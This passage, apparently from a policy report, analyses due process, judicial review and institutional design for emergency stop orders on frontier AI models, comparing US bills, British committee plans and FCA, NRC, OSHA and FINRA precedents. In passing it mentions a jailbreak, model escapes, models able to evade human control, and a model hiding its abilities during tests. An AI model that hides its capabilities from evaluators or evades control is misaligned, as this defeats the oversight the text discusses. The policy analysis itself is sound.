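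The Secretary has to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with secrets removed, but not provisional orders. Harrier could therefore be unavailable for six weeks while only Congress and the developer had been told why.

### Whether officials could still use export law

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. No other statute could authorise such a restriction unless it mentioned section 8, and a developer could sue to block an unauthorised one. This largely addresses the worry that officials would use an older law to avoid a careful procedure.

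The bill might not have prevented the June order against Anthropic. Lutnick's stated reason was diversion to foreign military intelligence, and the department could argue that this is a different ground from catastrophe. Anthropic would answer that officials acted because of a jailbreak and its possible use in cyberattacks, so catastrophe was a "substantial part" of the reason, which is enough under the bill. A court would have to work out the real motive from the department's written records. Congress could close this gap by applying the rule to any order that takes a frontier model off the market, whatever reason officials give.

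### Acting before a hearing

Due process usually requires a hearing before the government takes property, and the modern test for exceptions comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge, a Virginian, lost his disability benefits after officials reviewed a questionnaire and reports from his doctors. He said that they should have heard him before stopping the payments. The Supreme Court disagreed after weighing three things:

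- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much another safeguard would help
- what the extra safeguard would cost the government and the public

Harrier's developer would lose a great deal, but a company can normally survive a few weeks without one product better than a disabled man can survive without income. A start-up with only one model has a stronger complaint. The developer has a better argument than Eldridge did about the risk of mistakes. The Court trusted his doctors' reports partly because they were routine, and a test of a new model's safeguards is not. The developer also could not recover lost sales if it won later, whereas Eldridge could have recovered his missed payments. The public's interest in avoiding a pathogen attack outweighs most of these concerns while the danger is urgent.

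The closest precedent is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). A federal law required officials to halt a surface mine immediately if an inspection found a danger to the public or a threat of serious environmental harm. Mine owners in Virginia argued that they deserved a hearing first. The Supreme Court upheld the power to halt mines without one, calling the protection of health and safety one of the oldest reasons for acting before a hearing. When the owners pointed out that inspectors made mistakes, the Court replied that mistakes occur in any regulatory programme and that the question was whether the procedure could be fair.

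Two features of the mining law helped the government. It defined the dangers specifically, which limited inspectors' discretion, and it required an answer within five days when an owner asked for temporary relief. H.R. 9925 is weaker on both points. Its definition of "imminent" is circular, and the developer may wait 30 days for a decision on its hearing, or 14 days if it asks the Secretary to lift the order.

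That wait is probably still lawful. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court let banking officials suspend a bank president without a prior hearing, under a statute that could leave him waiting 90 days for a decision. But a grand jury had already indicted him, so someone outside the agency had found reason to suspect him. Nobody outside the Commerce Department has to review Harrier before the order takes effect.

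In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a 15-day suspension that New York's racing authorities imposed on a trainer, John Barchi, after a horse he trained tested positive for a drug. The Court accepted that they could suspend him on the test result before hearing him. It still found a violation of due process, because the law did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards and he could have served the whole suspension before getting one. The June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days. Under H.R. 9925, a provisional order of that length could also end before any hearing, because the Secretary would have 30 days to hold one.

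Aviation law has a better safeguard. When the Federal Aviation Administration revokes a pilot's licence with immediate effect, the pilot has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board to review whether there is an emergency, and the board must answer within five days. An AI statute could let a judge or an independent panel decide only that question.

Under H.R. 9925, by contrast, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on claims that section 8 or the Secretary's authority under the Act is unconstitutional. A claim that the Secretary had misread the test results would have to wait for the final order. A six-week wait will be much harder to defend if judges treat a model's output as speech.

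Daily penalties make the wait more serious. In *Ex parte Young* (1908), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish defiance of its railway rates so heavily that no company would dare to test them in court. A developer that thinks an order is unlawful faces the same problem at $10 million a day. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld a comparable scheme for toxic-waste clean-ups in *General Electric v. Jackson* (2010), but under that scheme a company could refuse to comply, wait for the government to sue, and avoid the fines if its reason was good enough. H.R. 9925 contains no such defence, although a judge could set a penalty below the maximum. Once an order is final, the developer cannot challenge its validity in the penalty case and has to bring its own lawsuit.

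### When the experts disagree

That lawsuit would go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a timetable within ten days. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the judge suspends it. Intuit sought a friendlier court by taking its advertising case to the appeals court based in New Orleans, but developers could not do the same.

The judge could set aside a final order only if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". The Supreme Court explained this standard in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers v. State Farm* (1983), a case about the Reagan administration's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in cars. A judge does not decide whether the officials were right, but sets aside a decision if they relied on things Congress did not want them to consider, ignored an important part of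 the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts their own evidence.

The developer would lose if its only evidence was a respected biologist's opinion that Harrier's recipe would fail. It would have a good chance of winning if the testers' own records showed that the recipe had failed in a laboratory and the Secretary had ignored this. It might also win if the Secretary had banned Harrier completely without explaining why blocking questions about biology would not be enough.

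Judges in Washington have long deferred to regulators on uncertain dangers. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the appeals court there upheld limits on lead in petrol by five votes to four. The statute covered additives that would "endanger" public health, and the evidence that lead from exhausts was harming people was suggestive but incomplete. The majority reasoned that a law against endangering people lets officials act before the harm is certain and draw conclusions from trends and incomplete data. Judges could readily read a law about "catastrophic risk" the same way.

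Two of the judges who voted to uphold the limits disagreed about how judges should review scientific decisions. David Bazelon thought that judges without scientific training should make sure officials had presented the evidence openly, but should not rule on the science itself. Harold Leventhal answered that Congress had told judges to review these decisions, so they had to learn enough science to do it. Bazelon's approach is harder to follow in AI cases, because testers have reasons to keep their methods secret.

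Courts sometimes reject an agency's science. In *Gulf South Insulation v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), a federal appeals court threw out a ban on a foam insulation that gave off formaldehyde. The commission had estimated the cancer risk largely from one experiment on 240 rats, and had measured the gas mostly in homes whose owners had complained. A developer could make the same objections to a single jailbreak session, or to an estimate based on testers who are much better at attacking models than the public. The comparison is limited because Congress had told the court to apply a stricter standard than the one in H.R. 9925, and that court's rulings do not bind judges in Washington.

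Judges normally look only at the evidence officials had when they decided, so a developer that wants a court to consider its own tests of Harrier must run them in time for the Secretary's hearing. H.R. 9925 would help by giving the developer all the information the Secretary relied on. The bill makes no exception for classified material or the testers' prompts, though the department would surely try to withhold both.

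### Who decides in the rival texts

On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared Trahan's rewrite with two other frontier AI proposals. All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Trahan was adding audits of AI systems that help build their own successors. Her new version would leave stronger state laws in place, whereas the July text overrides many of them. It sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who led the July bill with her, has not joined the new one.

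Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he announced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Officials could then keep a model off the market without proving an emergency. This would reduce most of the due process problems above, because the developer would be asking for permission instead of losing something it already had.

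The drawback is that officials can also stop a model by doing nothing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) made this point about an earlier proposal for a gate before release, which would have had real force only if CAISI had the staff to keep up with every frontier model. It added that with about five frontier developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. MONITOR relies on private assessors, and its gate would also come too late to prevent escapes like July's.

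The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would test models before the developer's own staff could use them widely, and again before release. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also proposes emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

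Hashim and colleagues think this is the strongest of the three, partly because CAISI could limit how fast a company's models improve. They see its timetable as the main weakness. The Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months. Until then, the Secretary could stop a model without the standards or resident evaluators that are supposed to inform the decision.

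Under Anthropic's draft bill, which the company has shared with members of Congress, a judge would decide whether to halt a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the order, and that no other agency could suspend a model. The harm thresholds are the same as in H.R. 9925, but the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators who find such a danger would have 72 hours to report it.

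The critics object more to what the department would have to prove than to the judge. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects reactions, including one from the lawyer Nathan Calvin. He wrote that the department would have to show in detail, without any deference from the judge, that no alternative would prevent the catastrophe. The judge would also have to consider the harm to the developer. Calvin thought the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now.

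Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, also called the draft weaker than H.R. 9925 but defended part of the reasoning. Bullock wrote that someone who takes safety seriously might still limit emergency powers if they did not trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. Anthropic has reason to distrust it. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the administration had banned the company from the Pentagon four months before the June order.

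The company's position may have changed since the draft leaked in October. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed independent testing "with government authority to block models deemed unsafe", in the words of Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, whose summary of the proposal does not mention a judge.

The table compares these proposals with the export order Commerce used. A dash marks a point Hashim and colleagues do not cover.

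| | Trigger | Decider | Time limit | Standard of proof | Route to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **June 2026 export order** | Risk that a model reaches foreign military intelligence | Commerce Secretary | None | None published | Almost none |
| **FRONTIER Act, July text** | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Commerce Secretary | 45 days, then 90, renewable | "Adequate evidence" | District court in Washington, after a final order |
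| **MONITOR Act** | Any release of an advanced model | Commerce Department regulator | No release until approval | — | — |
| **SAFE AI Act draft** | Unacceptable danger before release; serious and immediate danger in an emergency | Commerce Secretary | — | — | — |
| **Anthropic's draft** | Same harm as FRONTIER, from three causes | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | 72 hours for evaluators to report | No alternative would prevent the harm; no deference | Starts in court |

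Other bills address parts of the problem. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep a working way to shut down their systems. The office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of its sponsors, complained that Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" in June. A stop order works only if the developer can obey it, so this bill would complement any of the proposals in the table. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent systems outright. Regulators would then not have to show that an individual model is dangerous, but people would dispute what counts as superintelligent.

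### Models wrongly stopped and wrongly released

A faster procedure leaves fewer dangerous models on sale but stops more safe ones. To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose testers examine 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. Developers release only a handful of frontier models a year, but using 1,000 gives whole numbers. The test catches nine in ten of the dangerous models and wrongly fails one in ten of the safe ones. A second test takes two weeks, is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first.

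| Rule | Safe models stopped | Dangerous models on sale in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after one failed test | 90 | 10 |
| Stop only after two failed tests | 9 | 19 |
| Stop after one failed test, release if the model passes the second | 90 for two weeks, then 9 | 19 |
| No release without a pass, with a second test for models that fail | All 900 during testing, then 9 | 19 |

Under the first rule, half of the 180 orders stop safe models. The second rule avoids most of those mistakes but leaves 81 dangerous models on sale for another two weeks before testers stop them. The third rule keeps those models off the market during the two weeks but also briefly interrupts 90 safe ones. The last rule, which is roughly MONITOR's, ends with the same totals as the third but makes every safe model wait.

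A model that fails the first test and passes the second is as likely to be dangerous as an untested one, because the two results cancel out. Of the 90 models with these results, nine are dangerous, or one in ten. Whether to release such a model depends on how bad the harm would be.

The results also depend heavily on how common dangerous models are. If only ten in the thousand were dangerous, 11 of every 12 orders issued after a single test would stop safe models. In practice, test errors are not independent. A model that hides its abilities in one test may hide them in the next, and a laboratory that repeats a faulty set-up will get the same wrong answer.

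H.R. 9925 comes closest to the third rule, because a provisional order gives the department up to 45 days to check its first result. But the bill does not require anyone to repeat the test. Congress could require a second team to reproduce the result before an order becomes final. Going by UK AISI's description of its own work, two to three weeks should be enough to reproduce many attacks, though not to repeat a trial with human volunteers.

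The July text has a good way to limit the harm from mistaken orders. The Secretary can restrict particular users, purposes or channels, or allow a model to run only with specified safeguards. An order that blocked Harrier's answers on pathogens would harm the developer and its customers far less than a complete ban, so officials could reasonably issue it on weaker evidence. In June, by contrast, Commerce at first left Anthropic no practical way to serve anybody. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that general access returned on 1 July.

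Developers would probably bear the cost of a wrong order. In March 1989 an anonymous caller told the American embassy in Chile that someone had poisoned fruit. Inspectors in Philadelphia then found traces of cyanide in two grapes, and the Food and Drug Administration kept Chilean fruit out of the country for several days. Nobody found any more poisoned fruit, and growers and importers said they had lost hundreds of millions of dollars. In *Fisher Bros. v. United States* (1995), a federal appeals court held that they could not sue the government for those losses. Section 8 provides no compensation either. Compensating companies for mistaken orders would be fairer, but it might make a Secretary hesitate in a real emergency.

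A judge can decide quickly. In 1979 the US government asked a federal judge in Wisconsin, Robert Warren, to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Warren issued a temporary order and then a longer one within the same month. He thought that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war, while wrongly blocking it would only delay an article. Most judges who heard a credible claim about a pathogen would probably reason the same way, unless a statute like Anthropic's draft required them to demand more.

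The government dropped that case in September, after a newspaper printed similar information. Stop orders have the same weakness when a developer has let people download a model's weights. An order under H.R. 9925 would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly helped them break it, but not a stranger who had already downloaded the model and was running it independently.

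## Separating the functions inside one body or between several

The American proposals for stop orders give the final decision to a Commerce Department official or a judge, and much of the testing to somebody else. This separates the people who know what a model did from those who can act on it. Legislators can separate them within one body, between public bodies, or between government and private organisations. Regulators of finance, nuclear power and workplaces have tried all three, and the separation failed at different points.

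### A committee inside the financial regulator

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises banks, brokers and insurers, investigates them and fines them. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 allows this, but when the FCA takes a formal decision against a company, at least one of the people deciding must normally have had no direct part in establishing the evidence.

The FCA goes further for contested fines and bans. Its investigators send their file to the Regulatory Decisions Committee, whose members are mostly part-timers from business, law and public life. Only the chair is an FCA employee. If the committee accepts the case, it sends the company a warning notice and shows it the evidence, including any that might undermine the case. The company can reply in writing and in person before the committee decides. If the company still disagrees, it can go to a tribunal, which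 hears the evidence afresh and can change the fine.

The committee used to be less separate from the investigators, who could talk to it without the company under investigation knowing what they said. In 2005 a tribunal cut the insurer Legal & General's fine from £1.1 million to £575,000, in a case about how it had sold investments to people with mortgages. After a review later that year, the committee got its own lawyers, and investigators had to share with the company whatever they told the committee.

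This design would help a small AI body. The fictional Model Safety Agency had forty technical staff, and perhaps everyone who understood the evidence had worked on Harrier. A dozen part-time members could hear that case, and the agency would not have to build a second laboratory. Any member who consulted for a rival developer would have to stand aside.

Separating functions inside one body slows decisions. Until 2021 the Regulatory Decisions Committee of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) handled many protective decisions, such as telling a firm to stop taking new customers or cancelling its authorisation. That November the FCA moved most of these to its own managers and left the committee with contested disciplinary cases. The FCA argued that managers closer to the work could act sooner and would be accountable for the result. A year earlier an independent review had criticised the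 FCA's supervision of London Capital & Finance, an investment firm that collapsed owing about £237 million to some 11,600 people. Law firms objected that managers would find it hard to turn down their colleagues' recommendations. The rule requiring an uninvolved decision-maker still applies, but a sufficiently senior manager can set it aside in an urgent case.

A stop order resembles the decisions that the FCA moved from a committee to senior managers. If a British AI regulator copied the FCA, a senior manager would order Harrier off the market, and an independent committee would decide much later whether to fine its developer. That sequence is reasonable, but the committee would have no part in the decision that harms the developer most. The developer could go straight to the tribunal, but on this kind of order the tribunal can only dismiss the challenge or send the matter back to the regulator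 to reconsider.

Settlements also bypass the committee, because senior managers approve them. Most companies fined by the FCA settle in return for a discount of up to 30%. A developer losing sales every day would have more reason to settle than a bank.

### Nuclear advisers and nuclear judges

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over safety regulation from the old Atomic Energy Commission, has an advisory body and a decision-making body that check its engineers' work.

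The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards has at most 15 members, mostly scientists and engineers from outside the staff. It reviews the staff's safety analysis of each application to build or run a power reactor and sends its own view to the commissioners, who can reject it. The committee gained its legal status after a dispute about Fermi 1, a reactor near Detroit. In June 1956 the committee advised that nobody yet had enough information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. The commission withheld the advice and issued a construction permit two months later. After members of Congress found out, Congress passed a law in 1957 that gave the committee a statutory basis and required it to publish its reports on licence applications. Part of Fermi 1's fuel melted in 1966, without harming anyone.

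UK AISI's advisers are now in roughly the same position as the reactor committee in 1956, because a minister can keep their warnings private. If advice is published, officials can still decline to follow it, but they have to explain why.

The second body is a panel of judges from which the agency forms three-member Atomic Safety and Licensing Boards. A board normally has one lawyer and two scientists or engineers. When local residents or a state government challenge a licence, the agency's own engineers appear before the board as one party among several. They may not discuss the disputed issues privately with the board. Section 554(d) imposes a similar rule in other formal cases.

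A dispute in Utah shows the boards at their best. A group of power companies wanted to store spent nuclear fuel in a desert valley that F-16 fighters flew over, and the state objected. The commissioners had set a limit of one in a million a year on the chance of a serious accident from a crash. In 2003 a board put the chance of a jet hitting the site at more than four in a million a year and refused to approve it. The companies then presented evidence that most crashes would not break open a storage cask, and in 2005 the board accepted this by two votes to one. The commissioners had chosen the limit, and people who understood the engineering decided whether the evidence met it. An AI body could divide the work this way if somebody with authority were willing to set a limit. The drawback is that the process can be slow, as the companies applied in 1997 and got their licence in 2006.

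Licensing boards at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission have no staff or money of their own, which can leave their rulings without effect when a project is politically contested. In 2010 a board refused to let the Energy Department withdraw its application for a nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a project that President Obama opposed. The commission's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, had the staff wind down their review anyway, citing the budget. The commissioners later split evenly on the board's ruling, so it stood but had no effect. The review restarted only after an appeals court ordered it in 2013.

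Both bodies are weaker than they were. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to reduce the advisory committee to the legal minimum and to decide on licence applications for new reactors within 18 months. The hearings may change too. Congress sent the president a permitting bill on 1 December, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026). A Senate amendment to it, the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), has a section on nuclear licensing headed "Updating Hearing Procedures".

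### Three bodies for workplace safety

In 1970 American unions wanted the Labor Department to write workplace safety rules, inspect employers and judge the cases. Business groups wanted independent boards to do much of it. Congress compromised by dividing the work among three bodies:

- The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), in the Labor Department, writes the rules, inspects workplaces and proposes fines.
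- The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), in the health department, does research and recommends rules.
- The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which belongs to neither department, hears employers' challenges.

In US workplace safety, NIOSH corresponds to an AI safety institute, OSHA to an AI regulator and the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission to a tribunal. OSHA inspectors cannot judge their own cases, a separation that business wanted.

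OSHA has been slow to turn NIOSH's findings into rules. In 1974 NIOSH recommended a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air for silica dust, which scars the lungs. OSHA adopted that limit in 2016. The split between the agencies does not explain the whole 42-year delay, because industry fought the rule and White House reviewers held a draft for about two and a half years. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office found that 58 significant rules OSHA had issued since 1981 had taken more than seven years on average, and one had taken 19. The auditors mainly blamed procedural requirements, changing priorities and strict judicial review. But they also found that OSHA did not use NIOSH's expertise consistently, and they recommended closer cooperation.

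Putting the researchers in another department also left the regulator unable to protect them. In April 2025 the health department laid off most of NIOSH's staff, and OSHA had no say in the decision. The department later reversed many of the cuts.

The boundary between the regulator and the judges has caused more litigation. An employer that contests a citation in good faith within 15 working days generally need not fix the hazard until the case ends. OSHA has to ask a federal judge for an order to close a dangerous workplace. Its officials told Congress in 2010 that they had found 33 cases, over about a decade, in which someone died at a site while the employer was still contesting an earlier citation there. The deaths could have had other causes, so that figure does not prove that quicker repairs would have saved anyone.

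Mining has a similar review commission. After Congress raised fines for mine safety violations in 2006, operators contested many more of them, and the commission's backlog grew from roughly 2,000 cases to more than 16,000 by 2010. Delay does less damage in mining, though, because an inspector's order to clear a dangerous mine takes effect at once and stays in force during the challenge. An AI law that separates issuing orders from adjudicating challenges to them should follow the mining rule for stop orders. Otherwise a developer could keep a dangerous model on sale by contesting the order.

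For twenty years it was also unclear whether OSHA's or the review commission's interpretation of a safety rule should prevail. George Robert Johnson, a lawyer who studied both systems, argued in 1987 that much of the friction arose because Congress had not specified this. The Supreme Court settled the question in *Martin v. OSHRC* (1991). OSHA had cited a steel company because respirators did not fit 28 of its coke-oven workers, and the commission had dismissed the citation on a narrower reading of the rule. The justices unanimously told courts to defer to the Labor Secretary, reasoning that the department writes the rules and sees more of the problems with them, while the commission sees only the cases that employers contest. An AI law could avoid a similar dispute with one sentence stating whether the regulator's or the tribunal's interpretation of a safety standard prevails.

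A separate tribunal also cannot work if too many of its seats are empty. The review commission has three seats and needs two commissioners to decide a case. It lost its quorum in April 2023, and two years later it had no members.

### Two committees' plans for Britain

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's plan of November 2026 looks rather like the American workplace system. UK AISI would supply technical evidence, ministers would decide which risks the country accepts, and a new regulator would enforce the resulting rules. The regulator could issue stop orders and require companies to get independent verification of their safety claims. According to SCL, a material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.

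The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee would leave UK AISI out of enforcement because of how the institute works. The committee's summary attributes the institute's record to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and the committee wants both "protected and strengthened". A separate regulator fits that aim because developers could keep talking to institute staff who cannot punish them.

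The committee also wants a statutory power to obtain models, but the plan leaves a gap over who would hold it. If UK AISI holds it, the institute stops being a voluntary partner. If the regulator holds it and passes the models to UK AISI, developers will reasonably assume that UK AISI passes its test results back to the regulator.

Britain has at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, and none that deals only with AI. Witnesses told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that people harmed by an AI system often cannot tell which regulator to complain to, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. The committee's examples of harm include software that flags workers for discipline without good cause and profiling that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic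 prisoners. It concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that gaps between regulators leave such people without redress.

In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed one statutory oversight body for the whole economy. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* says the body would test AI systems, approve high-risk uses in advance, order systems off the market, publish binding codes, punish companies that broke them, and order remedies for individuals who could not afford to sue. All these functions would sit in one body, and the list does not mention any separation of staff within it. Under the law on bias, such a body would need something like the FCA's committee.

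The committee's "single" body would replace the present patchwork but would not cover everything. The committee treats UK AISI separately and wants it on a statutory footing, with developers of powerful models obliged to submit new ones to it for testing. Britain would then have two statutory bodies testing AI. They would overlap on the most capable models, which the committee also wants to regulate most strictly. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the committee's recommendation to prohibit very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including those able to evade human control. UK AISI is the obvious body to test whether a model can do that. Its findings could therefore decide whether a model is legal, even though it has no enforcement powers, so the law would have to set out how the regulator receives those findings and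 whether it may disagree with them.

Both committees thus keep UK AISI out of enforcement. They differ over how much a regulator should cover and whether developers should have to submit models to the institute. The business committee worries mainly about a handful of frontier developers, and the human rights committee about every employer, police force and landlord that uses AI. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), three lawyers at the firm Brabners, object in *AI & Human Rights* that a regulator for every sector could apply one approach to very different uses and lack specialist knowledge of fields such as healthcare. Their objection is fair for hospitals and law firms but weaker for frontier models, because no existing regulator specialises in them.

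Outside Parliament, groups disagree about whether UK AISI should become a regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that it should become an independent technical body at arm's length from ministers, but not a regulator. The campaign group ControlAI wants UK AISI to enforce safety standards for frontier models, and would place it under the technology department, which Burnham has since broken up.

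Ministers have not decided whether to separate the functions inside one body or between several. In evidence published by UK Parliament, the AI minister told the human rights committee that government should build capability first and that "static forms of regulation" may not suit where the technology is going. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline for answering the committee passed without any commitments. A reply to the business committee is due in January under the usual two-month convention.

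### Verifiers that developers hire

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would move much of the testing out of government. An Under Secretary of Commerce would license private verifiers. Applicants would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and submit their proposed tests, their procedure for getting a developer to correct faults, and their method of keeping up with the technology. Each of the largest developers would hire a licensed verifier, which would assess the developer continuously and have access to its unredacted records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

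Besides referring imminent dangers to the Secretary, the verifier would send the Under Secretary its assessment reports.

The verifier would also make a judgement that looks more like policy than testing. Under the bill, it must assess whether a developer's safeguards are enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier who decides that help with drug discovery outweighs a small chance of help with a pathogen is deciding how much risk the country accepts in that case. The British business committee wants ministers to make that choice, whereas the American bill gives it to a contractor, although the Under Secretary could limit the contractor's discretion by issuing detailed rules on assessments.

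The bill tries to keep verifiers honest by putting their licences at risk. The Under Secretary must revoke a licence if models that the verifier approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the fault, recommended an adequate correction and been ignored. This gives verifiers a good reason to report every weakness they see, but also a reason to pad their reports with warnings they can cite later.

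Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed the model, argues that competing verifiers will improve their methods faster than a statute could. It also complains that the government would have too few tools to make a company close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. The danger of competition is that a developer can choose the most lenient verifier.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how large that effect can be. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2013 that auditors found 7% of plants over the legal limit for particles, while independent measurements showed that 59% were. For a random half of 473 plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were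 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution.

An AI law could copy all three changes cheaply. The largest developers would pay into a fund, the Under Secretary would assign verifiers, and CAISI would repeat a sample of their tests. The July text instead relies on conflict-of-interest rules, disclosure of funding, and a yearly report from the Government Accountability Office on whether verifiers are independent. The comparison with Gujarat is not exact, because measuring dust is much easier than measuring what a model can do. A false pass would be harder to detect in AI, and the pressure to give one could be greater.

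### A self-regulator for frontier AI

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, non-profit corporation that writes rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms, inspects them, brings cases against them and hears those cases in its own panels. Its members fund it, and the law requires nearly every firm that deals with the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules and can review its punishments.

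Under Hassabis's proposal, companies would submit models up to thirty days before release to be tested for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then required for selling in the United States. Three days after Hassabis published the proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. These details come from the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi advised CAISI's parent agency on AI.

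They think the form is workable but that its funding is a serious problem. The closest comparison they see is the credit-rating agencies, whose customers paid them to grade the securities that failed in 2008. FINRA's answer is a board with more public members than industry ones. The problem is worse in AI because fewer companies would share the cost. No single brokerage matters much to FINRA's budget, but if five developers funded an AI body equally, each would supply a fifth of its budget. A levy fixed by law would help, since a company could not then threaten to stop paying. British financial firms fund the FCA through compulsory fees and cannot switch to another regulator to avoid them.

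The three authors also point out that such a body would hold unreleased models from every leading laboratory, which would make it a prime target for spies. FINRA has never had to handle findings that are national secrets. Allies may also refuse to accept an American industry-funded body as the judge of international standards.

Their main recommendation is to separate three jobs from the start, in structure and in funding:

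- writing the specifications that define "safe" and "tested"
- building the shared tools and infrastructure for testing
- carrying out the evaluations

No money from AI companies should fund the first job. Industry would pay for the tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that already runs AI benchmarks.

Unlike most proposals, this one divides testing itself. It protects the pass mark, where a company's influence would do the most harm, and lets several evaluators share expensive equipment. But a fault in the shared equipment would give every evaluator the same wrong answer, so somebody should keep the ability to test a model without it.

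### How much power a private body can hold

American courts limit the powers Congress can give private organisations. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a revised coal law under which producers proposed prices and a federal commission decided. A 2025 case on telephone subsidies confirmed that a private body may propose, calculate and advise as long as officials keep real control.

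*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024) applied that idea to an order that puts a company out of business. A FINRA panel ordered the expulsion of Alpine, a Utah brokerage that FINRA had accused of misusing customers' money. While Alpine appealed, FINRA accused it of breaking an interim order and began a faster proceeding to expel it immediately, which would have closed the firm before the SEC could review the case. The federal appeals court in Washington held that Alpine was likely to succeed in arguing that this gave a private body too much power. It barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for requesting a review had run out. The majority let FINRA continue the proceeding, though Judge Justin Walker would have stopped it entirely. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025.

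A private AI body that could keep a model off the market on its own would meet the same objection, at least if participation were compulsory. Congress could avoid this by letting the body recommend a stop order that takes effect only when the Commerce Secretary signs it. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers probably avoid the objection because they only refer dangers to the Secretary. But someone in government must then understand the evidence well enough to sign responsibly, so government testers would still be needed.

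The law is less settled on investigations. In 2020 Congress created a private authority to police doping and safety in horse racing under FTC supervision. One appeals court ruled that the authority could not investigate and sue on its own initiative, but two others upheld the arrangement. In 2025 the Supreme Court told the lower courts to reconsider.

A private AI testing body might escape some of the constitutional limits on government searches. Courts have mostly treated FINRA as a private body, so brokers cannot refuse its questions by citing the Fifth Amendment. The AI body would lose some of this advantage if officials directed its work, and *Carter Coal* and *Alpine* require officials to stay involved.

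### What a boundary costs

The table sets these arrangements side by side, with the American workplace system as the example of separate public bodies.

| Design | What crosses the boundary | Who decides | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
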